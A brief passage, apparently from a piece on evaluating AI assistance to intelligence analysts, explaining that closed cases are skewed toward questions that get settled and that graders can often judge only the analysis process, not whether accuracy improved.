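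Closed cases are more realistic but not typical, because some kinds of question get settled much more often than others. Analysts eventually learn whether a fleet sailed, but they may not learn for decades whether a foreign leader seriously considered an attack and then decided against it. For questions like that, graders can check whether an analyst found the important reports, described them accurately and admitted how little they proved, but not whether the assistant made the final judgment more accurate.
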